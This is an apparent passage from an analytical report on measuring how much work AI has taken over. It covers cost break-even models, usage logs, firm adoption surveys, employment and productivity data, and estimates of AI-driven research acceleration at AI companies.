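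Li and colleagues used 2024 pay levels, which raised engineering costs to $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. They assumed that firms need a separate model for each subtask, and the truck inspection has about 20. They also budgeted for eight people to label every training image, 1,000 rounds of trial training, and retraining six times a year instead of once. The more frequent retraining probably matters least, because Svanberg and colleagues tried a two-month schedule in their own model and it had little effect.

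Shared services raise both figures because they spread the setup cost over more cases, which is also why the large manufacturer gains from AI and the small one does not. If every firm uses a system built by one vendor, the setup cost per case falls almost to zero. With one system per task for the whole economy, the share worth automating rises from 23% to 88% in the first study and from 10.8% to 99.6% in the second. In the second study, sharing only within narrowly defined industries raises it to 96.7%.

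These figures are upper limits. They compare the combined savings of all firms with the cost of one system, which assumes that a vendor could sign up every firm for free and would charge little more than its costs. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that any vendor would capture more than a fraction of its market. Firms may refuse to share their data, vendors have to pay salespeople, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound images.

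### General-purpose models

Both studies priced systems that a firm adapts to one task. Many firms now start with a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, whose developer has paid for the training and recovers that cost from many customers. If the model works without adaptation, the buyer's setup cost is small. In the warranty example, cutting setup and upkeep from $90,000 to $9,000 a year would lower the break-even volume from 30,000 claims to 3,000, and the small manufacturer's cost with AI would fall from $12 a claim to $3.90.

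Svanberg and colleagues had considered this possibility. Their cost estimates assumed a pretrained model and covered only adapting it, which members of the team later called the "last mile" in the Brookings article. They expected firms to keep paying for this adaptation for two reasons. First, developers lack the data that many firms need. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted AI to recognize its own parts in customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have enough labeled pictures of them. Second, they expected progress in general models to slow as training grew more expensive.

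The second prediction has held up poorly, at least for office work. The best GDPval score, for example, rose sharply between 2025 and April 2026. The first reason still matters. A firm can now often include its parts catalog in the request instead of training the model on it, but it still has to collect the information. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, examined a million requests that businesses and developers had sent to Claude through their own software. Across tasks, inputs that were 1% longer went with outputs that were only 0.38% longer. They suggest that complex work needs disproportionately more background information, which in many firms is scattered across databases and people's memories. Gathering it is a setup cost even if another company trained the model.

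When a worker opens a chatbot, setup costs almost nothing, and the main input is the worker's own time. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models this case. For AI to be worth using, an hour of supervising it must produce more of some kind of work than an hour of doing that work by hand. Even then, it may not be worth using if, for example, it speeds up first drafts for a worker who already writes enough of them and is short of time for meeting clients. As AI improves, it crosses an entry threshold, beyond which the worker uses it for part of the day, and later an all-in threshold, beyond which the worker only supervises it. The model counts time and attention but not money, so it fits a cheap subscription better than an agent that runs for hours.

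The 23% and 11% figures therefore can't be used as estimates for language models, which do different work and cost much less to set up. The comparison between AI and labor costs still applies, but the costs of checking and errors now determine the result more often.

### What business customers' spending shows

Appel and colleagues found that firms used Claude more for tasks that cost more to run, the opposite of what might be expected if cost limited what firms automate. They matched each request to an O\*NET task and calculated the average price customers paid for each task, which depends on how much text Claude reads and writes. Across groups of occupations, tasks that cost 1% more were about 3% more common. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated the sample.

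Tasks that cost more to run with AI also tend to be more valuable. Suppose a programming job costs $2 in computing and replaces $100 of labor, while a sales email costs $0.10 and replaces $2. The programming job costs 20 times as much to run, but that is only 2% of the cost of the labor it replaces, compared with 5% for the email. A firm that cared only about cost would choose the programming job first.

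Appel and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing tasks within the same broad occupational group and with similar patterns of interaction with Claude. Among these tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. If the relationship is causal, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%.

That estimate still covers only tasks that customers chose to give to Claude, many of which may be far cheaper with AI than with labor. It misses tasks that every firm rejected as too expensive, and many customers near the break-even point, who would respond most to a price cut. The price of a request also leaves out the costs of checking, errors and setup, which may be what deters firms. Records of tasks that firms considered and rejected, or of how use changed after a price cut, would be better evidence.

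### What an agent costs per finished task

Agents can work for hours and use far more computing than a chatbot uses for one answer. Running costs can still be small compared with workers' pay. They were in GDPval, but the cost of review and rework offset most of GPT-5's cost advantage.

Running costs may matter more as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord notes that METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can do, but not what doing it costs. He calculates an agent's hourly rate by dividing the cost of its run by the hours a person would need for the same task. He found moderate evidence that this rate is rising exponentially for the most capable models, which would mean that their costs are growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

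Other evidence shows that AI's cost as a fraction of human cost has not risen when each successive frontier model is measured at its own time horizon. When spending on each task is limited to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons grow almost as fast, still doubling about every three months. Neither these estimates nor the opposing ones include the cost of checking AI's work.

Failures can cost more than computing. *Agent economics*, a rough model from February 2026, combines the running costs of agents with Ord's idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. On this view an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If its half-life is *h* hours, it completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*), so it needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. Suppose each attempt costs a fraction *s* of the human pay for the task. If failed attempts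 are worthless, AI is cheaper only when

*t* < *h* × log₂(1/*s*).

With a half-life of two hours and a cost of 1/32 of human pay, AI is cheaper than labor for tasks of up to ten hours. Halving the price of AI raises this limit to only 12 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to 20. The formula also assumes that someone recognizes every failure for free. If checking each attempt takes 5% of the time a person would need for the task, the limit falls from ten hours to about seven. Even free computing would then raise it only to about 8.6 hours.

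According to *Agent economics*, the half-life can grow much longer only after a breakthrough in continual learning (AI that keeps learning from its experience), which some people expect to take 5 to 20 years. But under the paper's assumptions, the half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon, which has grown for years without such a breakthrough. The model is also too pessimistic about failed attempts. Reviewers in GDPval found some of GPT-5's losing work good enough to use, and if a person can repair a failed attempt in an hour, the agent does not need to start again.

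## Usage records and firm surveys: what has been switched

Two kinds of data come closest to measuring the deployed share. AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, and statistical offices and researchers survey firms about whether they use AI. The records describe tasks in detail but leave out everyone who uses another company's AI or none. Surveys can cover a whole economy, but most record little more than whether a firm uses AI. Neither measures how much of a task people used to do and how much of it AI does now.

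### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. An instance of Claude matches a user's request to the O\*NET task that fits it best, and Anthropic publishes the totals for each task. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto 2026), a Federal Reserve study, describes this basic method. In the first report, from February 2025, more than a third of the requests matched tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of the workforce.

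These figures are shares of requests, so they don't mean that AI does a third of programming. A third of Americans' requests to Claude could be about code even if Americans sent very few requests.

The method also identifies the task, not the person's job. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for writing and analysis that O\*NET lists under other occupations. About 35% of weekday conversations and nearly half of weekend conversations were personal rather than for work.

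O\*NET's task lists don't always fit the jobs they describe. Crane and Soto note that the tasks listed for software developers are mostly things like designing software and meeting clients, so developers appear to write little code. When a developer asks Claude for code, the request may therefore be counted under a different occupation.

### Telling delegation from assistance

Appel and colleagues sort conversations into five patterns and count two of them as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and then asks for corrections, such as making an email more casual. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, Claude assists the user by explaining something, working through a task with them, or checking their finished work.

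In August 2025, 77% of business use through the API followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. Directive conversations in the app had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months, but the trend toward automation then stalled. By November 2025, augmentation made up just over half of the app's conversations, according to Anthropic's January 2026 edition. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again, both in the app and through the API.

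Small changes like these may come from the measurement. Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations twice, using a newer and an older Claude model. The newer model classified 49% as automation, and the older one 45%.

Changes in products matter more. Anthropic's June edition compares ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work, with Claude Code, a programming agent that people also use for other things. A blog post takes 13 rounds in the median chat or Cowork conversation and a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. On Anthropic's 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. Chat records alone therefore increasingly understate how much people delegate.

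Even so, an automated conversation is not necessarily a deployed task. The record ends when Claude delivers its output, so it doesn't show whether the user rewrote the result or whether anyone would otherwise have done the work. If a shop owner asks Claude to translate product pages that she would otherwise have left untranslated, the conversation counts as automation, but no task has moved from a person to AI.

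### Observed and theoretical exposure

In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic used these records to measure "observed exposure," the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. The measure counts automated use in full and assisted use at half, and it weights each task by the time it takes. The paper compares this with theoretical exposure, which it measures using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%.

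The 94% includes tasks that people would still do, only faster. The 33% depends on whether people bring a task to Claude, not on how many of the workers who do that task use Claude for it. The two figures therefore shouldn't be read as a technical share and a deployed share.

Suppose an occupation has three tasks, which take 50%, 30% and 20% of its time. Claude's users delegate the first, get help with the second and do the third themselves. Observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%. If only one worker in ten uses AI this way, AI has taken over at most 6.5% of the occupation's work, even counting half of the work it helps with. Observed exposure can also understate AI use, because it leaves out work people do with ChatGPT, Gemini and other companies' models.

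The June edition adds a third measure, reported exposure. Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure in the same occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. Because the question is about ability, the answers are opinions about the technical share. About 30% of respondents have computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation.

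### What companies use ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy for their staff. The records include the organization behind each message and often the sender's job title. The main sample contains 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations six months after they adopted the product. Software sorted the messages by type of work, and no researcher read them for the study.

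The amount of text the models produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the growth. But the amount of text is a poor measure of tasks, because a model that writes answers twice as long doubles its output without doing any more tasks.

Within firms, employees in many kinds of job used AI. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. Writing, communication and summarizing information were the most common uses, but no single workflow dominated.

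This looks more like many people getting help with many things than like firms handing over whole tasks. But the data exclude the API, so we can't be sure. A firm that connected AI to its invoice software would probably use an API, and in Claude's records automated use is also most common through the API.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American firms. Every two weeks it contacts 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*) and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs a yearly survey of enterprises with at least ten people.

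Other figures come from smaller groups of firms. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), includes an industry survey of organizations. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the annual reports that about 500 of the largest listed US companies file with the financial regulator. They had a language model read the paragraphs about AI and score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and results).

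| Source | Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September 21 to October 4, 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, average of six surveys to October 2026 | Businesses with 250 or more employees | Same | 40.7% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU enterprises with ten or more people | Any of a list of AI technologies | 20.0% |
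| Industry survey, 2025 | Organizations that took part | Use somewhere in the organization | 88% |
| Executive survey, 2026 | Firms in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Annual reports, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | AI in production, with financial results expected | 21% |

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) presents official and industry figures side by side but does not merge them, because they cover different populations and define AI use differently. The Census Bureau's figures show how much the definition matters. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods and services, and about 10% said yes. In November it began asking about any business function, and the figure was 17.3%. A business whose office manager drafts emails with a chatbot clearly counts under the new wording but perhaps not under the old. The question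 then stayed the same, so the rise to 24.6% over the following eleven months is real growth.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In the October data Willison charted, 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Most firms are small, so a plain count of firms mainly reflects small ones. According to a Census working paper summarized in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, about 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms had 32% of all employees.

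Firm size can't explain the 88%, though, because even the largest size group in the Census data had a rate less than half as high about a year later. Part of the difference comes from older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand, since only 70% of the organizations in the industry survey used generative AI. A company of 20,000 people also counts as a user if a single team uses AI, and managers who agree to answer questions about AI may be more likely to work where people use it. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of the organizations in the same survey used AI agents.

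The S&P 500 companies are far larger than the average firm with 250 or more employees, yet their 21% is about half the Census figure for that group. Yu and colleagues use a much stricter standard: a company must score 4 or 5 and describe AI as working at production scale with financial results. Only 11% scored 5. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in these filings, which discourages exaggeration, but they can leave out AI they consider routine. A high score also doesn't require any change in how employees work. Meta scored 5 partly because of the AI in its products for users.

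### From firms to tasks

Suppose a survey finds that 20% of firms use AI. To estimate the deployed share, a researcher would need four other numbers: the share of all wages that these firms pay (*p*), the share of their employees who use AI (*u*), the share of those employees' work that involves AI (*t*), and the part of that work that AI has taken over (*h*). If the employees who use AI are paid the same on average as their colleagues, the deployed share by wage value is

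*D* = *p* × *u* × *t* × *h*.

In a hypothetical economy, 20% of firms use AI. These firms are larger than average and pay 40% of all wages. Half of their employees use AI for a fifth of their work. AI has taken over a quarter of that work, and people still do or check the rest. The deployed share is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%.

| Economy | Firms using AI | *p* | *u* | *t* | *h* | Deployed share |
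|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| Only small firms use AI | 20% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 0.25% |
| The same firms use AI much more deeply | 20% | 40% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Every firm uses AI, as in the starting case | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 2.5% |

The survey would give the same result for the first three economies, but their deployed shares range from 0.25% to 8%. In the last economy, every firm has adopted AI, yet the deployed share is still far below that of the economy where a fifth of firms use it deeply. A rising adoption rate is therefore weak evidence of how much work has moved to AI.

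The starting case is fairly close to some of the real figures. The Census working paper found that AI-using firms' share of employees was somewhat less than twice their share of firms, and the example assumes their share of wages is exactly twice their share of firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the example, the average employee at an AI-using firm uses it for 10% of their work. Hours of use don't measure the amount of work done, however, because an hour with an agent may cover a day's work.

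The formula leaves out AI that runs inside a firm's software without an employee opening it. If the firms in the starting case had also moved 2% of their work to AI in this way, the deployed share would rise by 0.40 × 0.02, or 0.8 percentage points, to 1.8%. A survey of workers could miss all of this use, because workers may not think of themselves as using AI for those tasks.

### What would show that AI replaced labor

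The best evidence of a switch to AI would be the hours people spend on each task and the amount of output, before and after a firm adopts AI. Few firms record hours by task, so researchers mostly rely on headcount and hiring.

Headcount can stay the same even when AI takes over a large part of a task, so payroll data may not show the switch. Suppose 100 people answer 100,000 customer requests a month, and AI takes over 20% of the requests. If the number of requests doesn't change, the firm needs only 80 people. If it grows by 25%, to 125,000, AI handles 25,000 and people handle 100,000, so the firm still needs all 100 people.

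Job postings should fall before headcount does, because firms can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. But postings also fall when borrowing gets expensive or sales drop, and a company can advertise a job it never fills. Researchers can therefore use headcount and postings as evidence that AI is replacing labor only if they also account for what else changed.

### Employment

Crane and Soto tried to make that correction for programmers, the group that uses AI most. Around 40% of US programmers work for companies that provide computer services to other businesses, so a slump in that industry could look like an effect of AI. They compared the actual number of programmers with the number there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of programmers as it grew or shrank. Programmer employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but its annual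 growth is about 3 percentage points lower than before, even after accounting for changes in the industries that employ them.

The method can't rule out other causes that affected programmers in every industry at about the same time. It also measures the net effect on jobs, not the number of tasks that moved to AI. Crane and Soto point out that AI that makes programmers faster could raise their employment if cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it. Slower job growth is therefore consistent with either a large amount of automation or very little.

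Young workers show the clearest change. According to Stanford HAI, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from 2024. In its March paper, Anthropic found no rise in unemployment in the occupations with the highest observed exposure, but found signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Both results are consistent with firms using AI for work they once gave to beginners, but also with firms cutting recruitment for other reasons, since junior hiring is often the easiest to cut.

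Most firms report no effect on employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about how AI had affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change. The Census working paper found that 66% of the firms using AI mainly used it to assist with tasks. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

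These percentages count firms, not jobs, so a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The question may also miss a firm that would have hired more people without AI, because its total employment has not changed.

Interviews suggest that many companies are in this position. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the summary in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that cut back on hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third left jobs empty after people resigned. One company had an agent check documents against its approval rules, then cut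 its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%.

The two-thirds figure can't be applied to the whole economy, because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who probably use AI more than most firms. The interviews are more useful for explaining how tasks can move to AI while layoffs stay rare. The document checks, for example, are clearly a deployed task, but the people who lost out were never on the company's payroll.

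### Productivity

Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised output by 14% to 15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing. Gains were smaller in tasks that need deeper reasoning. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of users said AI had made them faster. Yet nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, and Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a company's AI score and its revenue per employee.

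Both sets of results can be true if AI touches only a small part of each firm's work. In the starting case above, employees use AI for 10% of the work in firms that have adopted it. If AI makes them 25% more productive in that work, the work takes 20% less time, which saves 2% of the firms' total hours. For the whole economy, where these firms pay 40% of wages, the saving is 0.8%. Few executives could distinguish a 2% gain from normal variation in their business, and some of the saved time may go into extra checking or longer breaks.

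Yu and colleagues found higher profit margins among companies that had integrated AI deeply, with a J-shaped pattern in which margins dip before they rise. They stress that the link may not be causal. Profitable companies can more easily afford to reorganize around AI, and technology companies make up about two thirds of the firms with the deepest integration.

Executives expect larger effects soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Stanford HAI reports that a third of organizations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but this could mean a small fall in total employment. If a third of equally large firms each cut their staff by 2% and the others made no change, total employment would fall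 by about 0.7%.

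## Evidence from inside AI companies

Many forecasts of takeoff, the period between two levels of AI ability or impact, depend on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters therefore pay close attention to how AI companies use their own models, although these companies employ few people. The adoption lag should also be shortest at these companies, because staff can use a model before customers get it, know its weaknesses, and can rewrite the software around it when it fails.

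Much of the evidence concerns *uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies the output or speed of the people using it. Uplift doesn't measure the share of tasks that AI has automated. A researcher could have an uplift of 2x, getting twice as much done in the same time, because AI does half of her tasks alone or because it does half of every task.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them, most recently in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

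These shares cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers seldom delegate work that they expect an agent to get wrong, so the rate probably overstates the technical share of OpenAI's research. It isn't a deployed share either, because it leaves out the tasks that researchers did themselves.

The rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.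 But a changing mix can also hide progress. Earlier in the year, researchers had begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate of an unchanged agent.

OpenAI described its methods in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly failures, the published rates are too high. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention, so they were only partly automated. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

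Spending on agents has grown faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. For each day a researcher worked, agents ran for an average of 3.1 eight-hour days in August and 5.7 in October.

Neither figure measures finished work. A researcher who starts four agents on one problem and keeps the best answer has quadrupled the running time but completed only one task. The spending also doesn't prove that agents are cheaper than people. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, although it can't sell the computing its researchers use. The spending does show that the company values agents' work, even on tasks where they often fail.

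### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's measure comes closer to a deployed share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4, AI leads the work and completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

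Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index behind these figures. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. Anthropic then weighted the tasks by human working time.

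The deployed share differs from the 26% of work that AI leads, because AI does only part of that work and also does some of the work on which it collaborates, which is about 64% of the total. If AI did 80% of the work it leads and 30% of the work on which it collaborates, the deployed share would be 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.3, or 40%. If it did 60% and 10%, the deployed share would be 22%. Anthropic's levels don't show which estimate is closer to the true share.

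Using levels may also make change look more abrupt than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the count. The ratings may also be biased, because Claude models judged Claude's work. The task list is another source of error because it comes from a single month, so it can include work that people took up only because AI had made it cheap.

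### AI's share of the code

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. This measures AI's share of output in actual use, which can be much larger than the share of labor it saves. Suppose an engineer used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI now writes 90% of it. She saves 10.8 hours of writing but spends four more hours reviewing, so her net saving is 6.8 hours, or 17% of her week.

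The amount of code also grows when code becomes easier to produce. *When AI builds itself* describes Anthropic's growing delegation of AI development to AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Merging means adding finished code to a shared project. If people still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would account for seven eighths of the new total, or 87.5%, without having taken over any of the code-writing people did.

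Extra code may also be less valuable. One guess, published on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon study, gave a higher estimate in July 2026, arguing that the eightfold increase implies an uplift above 2x for individual Anthropic researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree.

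The effect of an eightfold rise in code on research output depends on how much of researchers' time coding took and whether more code can substitute for other work. In a standard economic model, if researchers divide their time as before and the new code is as useful as the old, the rise multiplies output by 8^α, where α is the share of time that coding took. The uplift is 1.5x if coding took a fifth of the time, 2x if it took a third and 2.8x if it took half. Suppose instead that each result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work takes half of the time. Then the number of results could at most double even if coding took no time, and most of the extra code would be unnecessary.

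Epoch AI tried to measure how much work the code represents. It collected the 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged between April 2025 and June 2026 into the public repository for Codex, the company's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It divided those hours among the days when contributors worked on the change, then added up each person's hours per day. The results cover 41 core contributors.

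| Quarter | Person-days of work | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI is multiplying some engineers' output. But the threshold is imprecise. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also inferred working days from the timestamps on the code, so an engineer who records three days' work in one evening would appear to have done it all in one day. Constant errors would not explain a rise from 1% to 8% in two quarters, but changes in who contributes or how they record their work might.

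Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or chosen a simpler design rather than spend 30 hours writing the same code by hand. The study also covers only one product, whose code is public, so its results may not hold for research on new models.

### What staff report and what trials find

Anthropic asks its staff how much AI speeds them up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that staff estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and uses the trend to forecast when AI will automate coding. The 4x is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary mean.

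METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and its own research on how badly people judge their uplift. Reported uplift also depends heavily on how the question is worded. The engineer in the example above cut her coding time from 12 hours to 5.2, so she could truthfully report 2.3x for coding or 1.2x for her whole job.

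In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months in exchange for access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person does about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6). The trade was hypothetical, though, and a team might manage without some colleagues for three months more easily than for three years.

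Randomized trials avoid this reliance on opinion. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Those AI tools are long out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason not to take self-reports at face value.

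A later trial, published by METR in February 2026, found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR considered this too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. This problem gets worse as AI improves. In the August update he wrote with Lifland and Halstead, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, and his own median estimate is 2x.

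Trials compare the time people need for the same task with and without AI. They miss the benefit of projects nobody would attempt without AI, and they don't easily capture a researcher running several agents at once. Self-reports can include both effects, but they can also reflect enthusiasm and guesswork. According to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, having AI changes what work a company does, so the share of work that AI does and the speed-up on current work both leave out part of its effect.

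Success rates give yet another estimate of uplift. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes explaining it and checking the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At October's success rate of 46%, she spends an average of 0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours, an uplift of about 1.5x. At March's rate of 23%, the uplift would be only 1.1x. If such tasks took half her week, the October uplift for her whole job would be about 1.2x. The real figure could be higher, since failed attempts often contain useful work, or lower if she doesn't notice some of the failures.

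### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

If researchers work twice as fast, their models don't necessarily improve twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. METR tried to measure progress directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

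METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

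News reports left out that this finding applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Research with unclear goals may not have sped up as much.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing did not explain it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7x that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If, for illustration, progress rises with the square root of research labor when computing is unchanged, a 1.7x speedup would require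 staff to be 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive.

A company has no control group, so the 80% is a judgment, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

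METR found that most of the speed-up comes from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic could therefore progress about twice as fast in the same autumn that its index showed no fully autonomous work.

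## Models of the whole economy and the meaning each uses

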